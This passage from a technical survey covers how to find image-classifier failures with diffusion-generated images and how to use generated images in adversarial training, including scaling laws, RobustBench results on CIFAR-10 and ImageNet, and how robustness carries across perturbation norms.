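The search can also miss a worse failure close to the one it finds. For Persian cats, it found that a green background raised the error rate from 0.11% to 0.64%, but the rate was 8.15% when the researchers wrote their own prompt with a cat walking in snow. Searching in words has the advantage that anyone who reads the caption can think of a variation and test it.

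### What retraining on these failures repaired

To get a training set, Wiles and colleagues captioned 7,500 difficult photographs and generated up to a thousand images from each caption. They kept images that a ViT-B/16 network misclassified, 9,536 in all. They then trained the network again with 5% of each batch from four fifths of this collection and 95% from ImageNet, and tested it on the remaining fifth:

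| Training images | ImageNet photographs | Held-out generated failures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 82.6% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet and generated failures | 82.1% | 88.1% |

Retraining makes the network slightly worse on photographs and far better on generated failures. But the held-out images came from the same generator as the training images, and some probably came from the same captions. The collection also covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a network that recognised the generator's style could rule out 800 wrong answers without getting any better at identifying what is in the picture. Wiles and colleagues don't report a control network trained on ordinary generated images of the same classes, which would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing failures. They also don't test the retrained network on photographs of the scenes that caused failures, such as flies on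 flowers.

### Searching over prompt attributes

Captions from observed errors lead to failures that have already occurred at least once. A trainer who knows where a classifier will be used can instead list the conditions in advance and test their combinations. Le Coz and colleagues did this for a ViT-B/16 dog detector, varying the weather, location, time of day, dog's colour and viewpoint. After they removed impossible cases such as indoor snow, 1,032 combinations remained. Generating fifty usable images for one combination took about 12 minutes on a single graphics card, or about 200 hours for all of them.

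Bayesian optimisation reduces this time by predicting which combinations are worth testing:

1. Test ten random combinations.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's accuracy from the attributes.
3. Choose the untested combination that seems most likely to be worse than the worst so far.
4. Generate its images, measure the accuracy, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

This found all of the worst 10% of combinations after about 300 tests, according to one of the paper's captions, or after testing about 40% of all combinations, according to its text. That would take 60 to 80 hours of computation. Random choice would need to test nearly all the combinations to find all the worst ones, and a standard software-testing method that covers pairs or triples of attributes did little better.

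Their predictor, a linear regression called Lasso, adds up a separate effect for each attribute value. It works well if blue dogs and foggy nights are each difficult on their own. It would be poor at predicting a failure like the one Leclerc and colleagues found, where the classifier missed an enlarged orange only in one mountain scene. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the search can overlook a combination that is difficult for an unusual reason. They didn't retrain the classifier. Anyone who does should probably leave out the blue and green dogs, for the same reason that Fremont and colleagues kept sideways cars out of their street scenes.

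### Optimising the prompt by gradient

With white-box access to both the classifier and the generator, a trainer can compute the prompt instead of guessing it. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, replaced the words of the prompt with five or ten adjustable embeddings w. Write c(w) for the resulting prompt and g(y, c(w)) for the images the generator makes from it with label y. With the classifier's weights θ fixed, they look for the prompt whose images have the highest average loss:

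$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g(y,c(w))}\big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\big]$$

The gradient runs from the loss to the pixels, then back through every denoising step to the embeddings. Yeo and colleagues used only five denoising steps during this search to limit the computation. Each adversarial prompt describes many scenes, much as the distribution that Ruan and colleagues searched for covers many bad viewpoints. The prompt is a list of numbers that nobody can read like a caption, so the trainer has to look at the images to find out what it does.

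Maximising the loss creates a problem that pixel attacks avoid through their small budget. The easiest way to make a classifier get "giraffe" wrong is to draw something other than a giraffe. Yeo and colleagues used several restrictions to keep the label true:

- **A mask.** They cut the animal out of a real photograph, overwrite its area with the original after each denoising step, and paste the original pixels back at the end. Only the surroundings are new.
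- **A photograph as the starting point.** The denoising begins from a noisy copy of the original picture instead of pure noise, so the result stays closer to it.
- **A different loss.** On photographs from wildlife cameras, the mask kept the giraffe intact, but the search added an elephant next to it. In pictures labelled "background", which should contain no animal, elephants appeared too. Yeo and colleagues therefore switched to maximising the classifier's uncertainty. An added elephant makes the classifier confident of "elephant", so the new objective discourages it.
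- **Early stopping.** In a task where the label was a depth map, they ended the search once the loss reached a set level, before the pictures stopped matching the map.

Even with correct labels, an adversarial prompt can lead to scenes that the classifier will never meet. The second part of the method pulls the images towards a target setting. It uses CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into embeddings that lie close together when a text fits an image. If e_t is the average CLIP embedding of some descriptions of the target setting and e_i that of some unlabelled photographs from it, the objective becomes

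$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\tilde x,y) - \lambda_t\,\lVert E_t(c(w))-e_t\rVert^2 + \lambda_i\cos\!\big(E_i(\tilde x),e_i\big)\big]$$

where E_t and E_i are CLIP's encoders for text and images, and the weights λ set the strength of each kind of guidance. A word such as "fog" or about a hundred photographs can be enough to define the target.

### Results on birds, wildlife and depth

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on a stricter version of Waterbirds, in which the 1,139 training images contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Adversarial prompts without guidance produced strange pictures that fooled the classifier but resembled neither setting. These prompts worked about as well as the plain prompt "nature" when few images were added, and worse when more were added. Adversarial prompts guided by text descriptions of the test settings mostly produced the missing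 combinations, and gave the best accuracy of all the methods when few images were added.

The wildlife task had seven classes, 6,000 training photographs and two test locations that were absent from them. Here the guidance came from 64 unlabelled photographs of each test location by day and by night, so the method adapted the classifier to known places and didn't test it on unknown ones. Yeo and colleagues made guided prompts against a ResNet-50 and against a ViT, then fine-tuned both networks on each set of images:

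| Added images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided prompt | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Guided, made against the ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| Guided, made against the ViT | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The ResNet-50 gained 11 points over unguided generation, but it gained just as much from images made against the ViT. Its gain may therefore come more from the target photographs than from images aimed at its own weaknesses. The ViT, by contrast, benefited only from images made against it.

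The depth experiments include a comparison that is missing for the classifiers. A network that estimates each pixel's distance had an average error of 4.93 on pictures with common corruptions. Fine-tuning it on images from the unguided prompt "room" gave an error of 5.03, while images from adversarial prompts that started from the original photograph reduced it to 4.20. An older augmentation that repaints the training photographs in random artistic styles reached 4.15 without a diffusion model. Both this augmentation and the adversarial prompts slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. The older method is the better one to try first against fog and blur, because a single adversarial prompt took about half an hour on a large graphics card.

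### Generating for the current weaknesses

Yeo and colleagues searched once, against a finished network. When they split the same work into eight rounds of searching and fine-tuning on the depth task, the result was about the same. In a longer training run the weaknesses have more time to change. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers from scratch on generated images alone and let the classifier steer the generator throughout:

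1. Generate a first set of images from the class names and train on it.
2. Check accuracy on real validation photographs at regular intervals.
3. When it stops improving, generate new images that the current classifier finds ambiguous.
4. Add them to the old ones and go on training.
5. After the last addition, lower the learning rate and finish.

Step 3 changes the denoising itself. At each step, a diffusion model has a direction in which the noisy image x_t becomes more plausible as a picture of class y, the gradient of log q_t(x_t | y), where q_t is the model's probability distribution for images at that noise level. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction, in which the classifier becomes less certain:

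$$\nabla_{x_t}\log q_t(x_t\mid y) + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t}H\big(p(\hat x_0)\big), \qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy H of the class probabilities p is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The classifier works poorly on noisy images, so the method applies it to x̂₀, a rough version of the final image made by removing all the predicted noise at once. The weight ω sets how strongly the entropy affects generation, and when it is zero the generator works as usual.

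High entropy is different from high loss. If the classifier assigns a bus a 99% probability of being a train, the prediction's entropy is only 0.06, compared with 0.69 if it assigns 50% to each class. The method is therefore unlikely to generate a clear train labeled "bus", but it also tends to miss confident mistakes, which may be the most dangerous ones.

With guidance of this kind, each image takes 1.82 times as long to generate, but the classifier needs far fewer images. On ImageNet, 640,000 guided images gave better accuracy than 13 million unguided ones. The trainer could also generate many ordinary images and keep only the most ambiguous. In a test with 100 classes, this took about five times as much computation as guidance to reach similar accuracy. Both methods made the classifier worse when Askari-Hemmat and colleagues pushed them too far, probably because many of the most ambiguous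 images are just bad images.

The classifier's errors on the added images support searching for hard images repeatedly during training. Images it got wrong when they were added had been easier for it earlier in training, so a set of hard images collected at the start would have missed some of them. For "school bus", the first guided images had odd colours or were nearly grey, while later ones showed unusual shapes and viewpoints. This change is encouraging for recognising turned buses, but it was seen in only a few sample pictures, and accuracy on turned buses was not measured.

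Several methods from 2026 develop the same idea. In each round, *PAPT++* (2026) holds the current classifier fixed and looks for images with a high loss, as Yeo and colleagues do, while a second term ties the denoising to a learned reference for the class. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) adjusts the generator's weights to fool a network that distinguishes generated images from photographs. It avoids sending gradients through every denoising step, and it penalizes implausible images because feedback from the detector alone can ruin them. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an attack that steers the denoising towards the boundary between the true class and a wrong one, to get images that resemble natural mistakes.

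### Wrong labels

Unlike a renderer, a generator may draw the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues generated ten images for each of 200 classes, and 3.95% of these 2,000 images did not show the requested class. In 1.45%, the object did not belong to the right family. Only the porcupine class was systematically wrong. Ambiguous class names can also cause errors, since a "walking stick" is either a cane or an insect. A prompt with two objects can produce an image that leaves out the important one.

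Those rates are for ordinary generated images. They rise when a trainer selects images the classifier seems to get wrong, because a picture of the wrong object usually looks like a classifier error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 generated images show the wrong object and the classifier fails on 0.5% of the rest, about 50 images. If the trainer keeps every image where the classifier's label differs from the prompt, about two thirds of the new training set will be mislabeled. This share rises as the classifier improves.

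Le Coz and colleagues used CLIP to compare each generated image with all 1,032 prompts, and kept the image only if its own prompt fitted best. This filter was so strict that some combinations needed hundreds of images to get 50. A filter like this can also remove useful images. If CLIP makes the same mistakes as the classifier on dogs seen from behind, it will discard some of the images needed for retraining.

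Filtering by the confidence of a classifier already trained on the task is even less suitable here. ALIA, an earlier method that writes its prompts with a language model and no feedback from the classifier, discards bad images this way. Yeo and colleagues couldn't use that filter because they had made their images specifically to confuse such a classifier. Leaving it out may not do much harm, as ALIA's results fell by only 1.4 to 2 points without it.

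People are slower but don't share the classifier's weaknesses to the same extent. At five seconds per picture, one person could look through all 9,536 failures that Wiles and colleagues found in about 13 hours. For a larger collection, people can check a random sample. If none of 300 sampled images has a wrong label, the error rate in the whole collection is probably below 1%. The sample has to come from the selected images, since the original ones contain fewer errors.

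### Little variety and the generator's style

Generated pictures tend to be typical. The ResNet-50 of Wiles and colleagues failed on 8% of ImageNet's test photographs of flies but only 0.48% of generated flies. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so 8% is four pictures, but the results for Persian cats (16%) and crayfish (18%) show the same gap. A classifier can look reliable on generated images because the generator seldom produces difficult ones. The generator may also overrepresent a rare feature. By one estimate, about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9 of 100 generated crayfish were.

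Stronger guidance towards the class makes this worse. According to *Generative Models* (2026), steering a diffusion model with a classifier for the requested class makes the images more realistic but noticeably less varied. Deliberate Practice instead uses its classifier to move the images away from the clearest examples of the class.

In *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025) gave the generator a real training photograph along with the class name. The photograph reduces confusion over ambiguous names and keeps the style close to the real data, but the generated images then all look like the photograph. They restored some variety by mixing the CLIP embeddings of two photographs of the same class and setting a random 40% of the numbers to zero. In a test with 90 classes, this gave about 4 points more accuracy than using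 an unaltered photograph, and 8 points more on the classes with the fewest real examples.

The style of generated images can also become a spurious cue. Networks can learn to detect generated images, at least those from generators whose output they have trained on. If a trainer adds generated pictures only for buses, a classifier may learn to associate the generator's smooth textures with buses. Trainers can guard against this by generating images for every class in similar proportions, including both easy and hard scenes. Yeo and colleagues' mask gives some further protection because the animal itself remains a photograph.

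### How many generated images to mix in

Generated images work much better as an addition to real photographs than as a replacement. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared their ImageNet classifier with one trained on real photographs and with an earlier one trained on far more generated images, without feedback:

| Training images | ImageNet photographs | Artistic versions | Sketches | Difficult photographs |
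|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 82.6% | 44.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 64 million generated, no feedback | 54% | 52.5% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| 9.1 million generated, with feedback | 55.1% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 13.4% |

Replacing all the training photographs with generated images reduced accuracy on ordinary test photographs by more than 27 points. The classifier trained on generated images did better on artistic versions of the objects, but most of that advantage was present without feedback. The generator has probably learned from many drawings and paintings on the web, and some of this variety reaches the classifier. On difficult photographs, which are closer to what a camera encounters, the classifier trained on generated images got less than half as many right as the one trained on photographs.

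Other researchers have used widely varying shares of generated images. Wiles and colleagues used 5%, which lowered accuracy on photographs by half a point. In their wildlife experiment, Yeo and colleagues added 2,224 generated images to 6,000 photographs, a share of 27%. With only 556 generated images, or about 8%, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower, compared with a drop of 9 points for ALIA's images, which don't depend on the classifier. Chen and colleagues filled half of each batch with generated images, in a task where most classes had only about 20 photographs. The best share also depends on the purpose of the images. Huang and colleagues add ordinary generated images to adversarial training to enlarge the training set, while the hard examples come from PGD. For scenes chosen because the classifier fails on them, the wildlife results suggest starting with a small share and increasing it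 only while accuracy on real validation photographs continues to rise.

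## Adding generated images to adversarial training

A generator can also supply images that are easy to classify. In the method behind the best CIFAR results, a diffusion model makes ordinary examples of each class, and PGD attacks them during training just as it attacks the photographs. PGD still searches for small pixel changes, and the generated images only give it more starting points, whereas Yeo and colleagues searched for prompts whose images fool the classifier. A generated image of a truck can be useful even if the classifier labels it correctly with full confidence, as long as PGD can find a harmful change to it.

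### Why robust learning needs more images

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one. An artificial example similar to theirs shows why. Suppose an input has 10,000 values. Each value averages +1 for buses and −1 for trains, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A simple learner takes its training images, flips the signs of the values for trains, and uses the average of all the images as its weights. It answers "bus" if the weighted sum of a new input is positive.

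After a single training image, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 5, so the weights are mostly noise. The learner still does very well on clean inputs because this noise largely cancels out in the weighted sum of 10,000 values. For a new bus, the sum averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,550. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.5 subtracts 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, which don't cancel. The mean absolute weight is about 4.1, so the attack subtracts about 20,000 and makes the learner classify almost every bus as a train. With ten training images, the noise in each weight shrinks to about 1.6 and the mean absolute weight to 1.5. The attack then subtracts about 7,500, and the learner classifies more than 99% of attacked buses correctly.

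In general, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's budget is ε, the learner needs roughly

$$n > (0.8\,\epsilon\,\sigma)^2$$

images before its score survives the attack. One image is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ stays below about the fourth root of the number of values. At that noise level, the number of images needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of values, while the number needed for clean accuracy stays at one.

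Extra photographs help in practice. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with additional unlabelled photographs. It reaches 59.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of published networks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same type of network peaked at 54.4% without extra images.

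Generated images can help even though the diffusion model usually learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. The diffusion model can't add information about trucks that those photographs don't contain, but it can generate plausible images that fall between them. A large network can memorise 50,000 photographs together with their attacked versions. In Wang, Pang and colleagues' run without generated images, robust accuracy ended almost 60 points higher on training images than on test images. Memorising millions of images is much harder, so the network has to find features that also work on new ones.

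### The recipe

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used up to 100 million images from an early diffusion model. Wang, Pang and colleagues kept most of this approach and changed the generator:

1. Train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training set, with the class as an input.
2. Generate images for every class. The requested class serves as the label.
3. Optionally, score the images with an ordinary classifier and keep the best for each class.
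4. Fill a fixed share of every batch with generated images and the rest with photographs.
5. Attack the whole batch with ten steps of PGD and train on it with the TRADES loss.
6. Train for much longer than usual, and use a running average of the weights as the final network.

The 2021 generator did not take a class as input, so its images needed labels from another source. Wang, Pang and colleagues got 63.4% robust accuracy with images generated for a given class, compared with 62.5% with images generated without one.

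In step 3, Wang, Pang and colleagues filtered five million generated images down to the one million with the highest scores, which should remove most pictures of the wrong object. For larger sets, they skipped the filter and used every image. The filter does the opposite of Wiles and colleagues' selection, which kept the images that a classifier got wrong.

Photographs made up 30% of each batch when there were one million generated images, and 20% when there were more. Other networks may prefer even fewer. In Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a vision transformer with access to 50 million generated images did best when they filled 90% of the batch:

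| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The CIFAR classifiers did almost as well when trained without any photographs, but the ImageNet classifiers of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues did much worse. The likely reason is that the CIFAR generator learned from CIFAR itself and closely copies its tiny pictures, whereas a text-to-image model produces images in its own style.

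Better generated images make the trained network more robust, up to a point. The usual measure of image quality is FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. With five denoising steps, the FID was 35.5 and the network reached 57.8% robust accuracy, which is still better than training without generated images. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.5 and 62.8% robust accuracy, and twenty steps gave 1.8 and 63.4%. More steps brought no further gain. Wang, Pang and colleagues also tried five other augmentation methods, such as masking part of an image or blending two, but none beat simple cropping and flipping.

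### More images or longer training

Training length is easy to misread in these experiments, because an epoch no longer means one pass through all the images. Wang, Pang and colleagues define it as 50,000 training images, the size of the original CIFAR-10 set, however many generated images there are. An epoch therefore takes as long as it did before. They trained the same network for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images:

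| Generated images | Epoch with best validation result | Robust accuracy at that epoch | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Adding generated images delays robust overfitting, and adding about half a million or more eliminates it. Beyond that, more images help little by themselves. Going from 1 million to 50 million added about one point.

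Larger collections of generated images help most with long training, which reduces robustness when there are too few images. With 20 million generated images, final robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 65.6% after 800 and 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training time from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on the training images falls as the collection grows. They concluded that some generated images must be difficult to classify robustly and that these make the network stronger. This doesn't follow, because a network that can no longer memorise its training images will score lower on them even if every one is easy. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than the original photographs, and suggest that image quality may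 not be the main reason these images help.

### From 55% to 72% on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues collected results on CIFAR-10 for different amounts of generated data, all under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth and the second is its width. ViT-B/2 is a transformer that splits images into patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
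|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The rise of almost 17 points can't all be credited to the generated images, because the network and the length of training also change from row to row. Going from 1 million to 20 million images added 4 points, but most of that gain depended on six times as much training. The step to 50 million images also used a much bigger network, which had already scored 65.5% with 1 million images and 400 epochs, about 2 points above the smaller network. The most reliable figure is the gain from the first million images, which was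 9 points in the experiments that held the network and the number of epochs fixed.

Clean accuracy rose as well, by more than 10 points over the series. The usual trade-off between the two did not appear here.

Training takes a lot of computation for such small images. A 2,400-epoch run attacks 120 million images, twelve times as many as the 200-epoch run in the first row, and generating the images beforehand adds to that. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a larger transformer, ViT-L/2, for 10,000 epochs. It reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy, the highest figure for CIFAR-10 in any of these studies. At the speed they report, the run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

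RobustBench did not list that network in early April 2026. The top CIFAR-10 entry was a WideResNet that was trained with 300 million generated images and scored 73.71%. Each of the ten highest entries either used generated images or built on a network that had. The best entry with extra photographs instead of generated images scored 66.6%, and the best with neither scored about 58%. The top CIFAR-100 entry, at 42.7%, was the network that Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained with 50 million generated images.

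*MeanSparse* (2024), the runner-up on CIFAR-10, adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. With this addition, the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and briefly appeared more robust than it was alone. An attack that replaced the operation's gradient with a smooth approximation then lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the network alone.

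### Diffusion features as a training signal

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model a second time, while the classifier trains. To predict the noise in a picture, a diffusion model has to compute internal features that describe what the picture shows. They ask the classifier to produce similar features, even when its own input is under attack:

1. Add a little noise to a clean training image and run it through the frozen diffusion model, recording the features from one of its middle layers.
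2. Attack the same image with PGD, run the result through the classifier, and record the classifier's features.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small trainable network, so that the two lists of numbers have the same length.
4. Add a penalty to the training loss that is lower when the two lists point in the same direction.

With h(x′) for the classifier's features on the attacked image, g for the small network and d(x) for the diffusion features, the loss becomes

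$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\cos\!\big(g(h(x')),\,d(x)\big)$$

where L_AT is the adversarial training loss and λ is 1.2. After training, the diffusion model and the small network are no longer needed, so the classifier is as fast as before.

The features help less when training includes generated images. Without generated images, they raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. They raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points with one million generated images, 0.6 points with 20 million, and 0.7 points for the transformer with 50 million.

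These features are not robust enough to use directly. A simple classifier on top of the frozen diffusion model withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network, but not attacks at the usual budget. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher needs to be a denoiser by training a network with the same architecture to classify noisy images instead. Using its features lowered robust accuracy to 62.6%, from 63.4% with no teacher, so learning to denoise seems to matter.

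Generated images and diffusion features seem to help in different ways. One measure is the smallest number of directions in the classifier's feature space that preserves 99% of its clean accuracy. This number was 14 with plain adversarial training, 11 when generated images were added, and 42 when only diffusion features were added. The classifier seems to use a few dependable features when trained with generated images and a wider range of them when trained with diffusion features. These results come from one type of network on CIFAR-10, and it is hard to tell from the number of directions what the features are.

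### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet starts with far more photographs, but its pictures are larger and more varied. Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images for it and trained two networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They also tested them with ℓ2 attacks, which the networks had not met in training:

| Network | Added to adversarial training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
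| ConvNeXt-B | Nothing | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Diffusion features | 74.53% | 51.77% | 44.65% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |
| ViT-B/16 | Nothing | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | Diffusion features | 76.23% | 52.95% | 55.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | Generated images | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |
| ViT-B/16 | Both | 76.86% | 55.53% | 55.81% |

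Generated images added 3 to 5 points of accuracy against the attack used in training, less than the first million did on CIFAR-10. However, the transformer's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 53.26% to 50.75%. The two attacks can change an image in different ways, so a network can get better at resisting one and worse at resisting the other. The fall is more than twice the variation between training runs, so it is probably real. ConvNeXt-B gained 3.5 points in the same test, though, and the diffusion features more than made up for the transformer's loss. Huang and colleagues' results are a good reason to test more than one norm after adding generated images.

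Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% on ImageNet in 2024 by training on real web images from a collection called DataComp-1B instead of generated ones. The highest ImageNet figure that *MeanSparse* took from RobustBench that year was 59.56%. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack with generated images and larger models. If that figure also applies to the customary budget of 4/255, generated images can match the web collection on ImageNet. That would not show that they contain as much information, because part of the result could come from the model's size or from the photographs used to train the generator.

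Wu, Huang and colleagues also found that the training loss began to oscillate and the network then overfitted, so they had to change the training to counter this. The smooth improvement from adding more images on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to larger datasets without extra work.

### Scaling laws and a limit near 90%

If more images, longer training and bigger networks all help, a trainer with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it among them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They fitted a formula to the loss under attack, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images:

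$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

A bigger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B and E both rise with FID, which is higher for lower-quality images.

For good images, the formula implies that the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and train on about 3.3 times as many images. With very poor images, a larger share of the computation should go into the network. The formula also implies that the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too big for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by spending the same computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and giving it more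 images. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point more than the larger one. This is good evidence for the formula within the range of their experiments.

A bigger run with 500 million training images produced the 73.71% that leads RobustBench. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computation than they tested. It is also based on a single family of networks. The ViT-L/2 of Wu, Song and colleagues trained on about as many images as the record WideResNet and scored more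 than a point higher, which suggests that another architecture can at least shift the curve.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked images to find the cause of the limit. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people from the research team and GPT-4, a general AI model that accepts images, tried to label the altered versions. Assuming they would have labeled all the other images correctly, the people would have averaged 90.5% accuracy on the full test set, and GPT-4 would have scored 85.3%. Some of the altered images no longer showed the original object. A horse, for example, could become too blurred to identify or turn into a fairly clear picture of another animal.

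An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%, and the estimate for people would be 96.5%.

A budget of 8/255 therefore seems too large for some CIFAR-10 images, although researchers chose it because it was supposed to leave the label intact. The number of such images is uncertain because there were only three raters, they knew the purpose of the study, and the blurry originals are hard to classify too. People's accuracy on the same images before the attack was about 25 points higher, but they still got more than one in ten wrong, so some of their roughly 10% overall error has nothing to do with the attack. The close agreement between people's 90.5% accuracy and the formula's limit may also be partly a coincidence,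 because the human figure depends on which images this particular network got wrong. A stronger network would leave fewer images to check. Under the same assumption, the estimate for people would then rise if they had got some of the newly solved images wrong, and otherwise stay the same.

Given this finding, a network at 74% on the leaderboard may be less than 26 points short of what is possible, but even on the valid images it scores about 17 points below the people.

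### Do the generated images resemble the test images?

*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) raises a different doubt about the CIFAR results. It found that robustness improved most on the test images with the closest matches among the generated images. Training on only the 1% of generated images most similar to the test images gave about the same robustness as training on all of them. The paper concludes that current benchmarks may overstate how well these networks would do on new images.

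Test-set leakage is unlikely to be the main explanation for this correlation on CIFAR-10, because the diffusion model of Wang, Pang and colleagues was trained only on the training photographs. It could copy a test image only if the training set contained a very similar one, and a classifier trained without generated images would then have the same advantage. Even without a leak, a good generator should produce images similar to the test set, because the test and training photographs come from the same source. Among 50 million generated images, many will be close to any typical test photograph. Typical photographs are probably also easier to classify under attack, which would produce the same correlation.

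The result with 1% is also less surprising than it sounds, because 1% of 50 million is still 500,000 images. In the experiments of Wang, Pang and colleagues, 500,000 generated images chosen without looking at the test set came within 2 points of 50 million in a run of 400 epochs. Images picked for their similarity to the test set should do better, because the choice passes on information about the test set. A trainer who doesn't know the future inputs can't make that choice. The gap between 500,000 and 50 million images may be wider in longer runs, where larger collections had more of an advantage.

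However, the generator is not always trained only on the classifier's training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues raised robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, from 21.6% to 23.4% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet's own training set, and to 31.3% with one trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the gain to 31.3% probably came from the additional photographs used to train the second generator, which may have included some of TinyImageNet's test images.

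The objection is partly valid even without a leak, because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 produces more images like those in CIFAR-10, and the test set consists of similar images. If the training photographs show trucks only from the front and the side, even 50 million generated images are unlikely to include an overturned truck. A tester could check how far the robustness extends by collecting new photographs of the same ten kinds of object from other sources, shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels, and attacking the network on those.

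## Which failures each method repairs, and how to choose

A retrained classifier will also encounter kinds of hard images that its training did not target. A network trained to resist small pixel changes may have to classify images taken in fog, and one trained on images of rotated buses may face adversarial attacks. Several experiments have trained a network on one kind of hard image and tested it on another.

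### Pixel attacks in another norm

Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, researchers often use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or both. The ℓ1 budget lets an attacker switch almost eight colour values from zero to the maximum, or move all 3,072 values by less than one step on the 256-step scale. For the combined training, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each image in both ways and trained either on both results or only on the one with the higher loss. The last column of the table gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the better attack for each image:

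| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, every example | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
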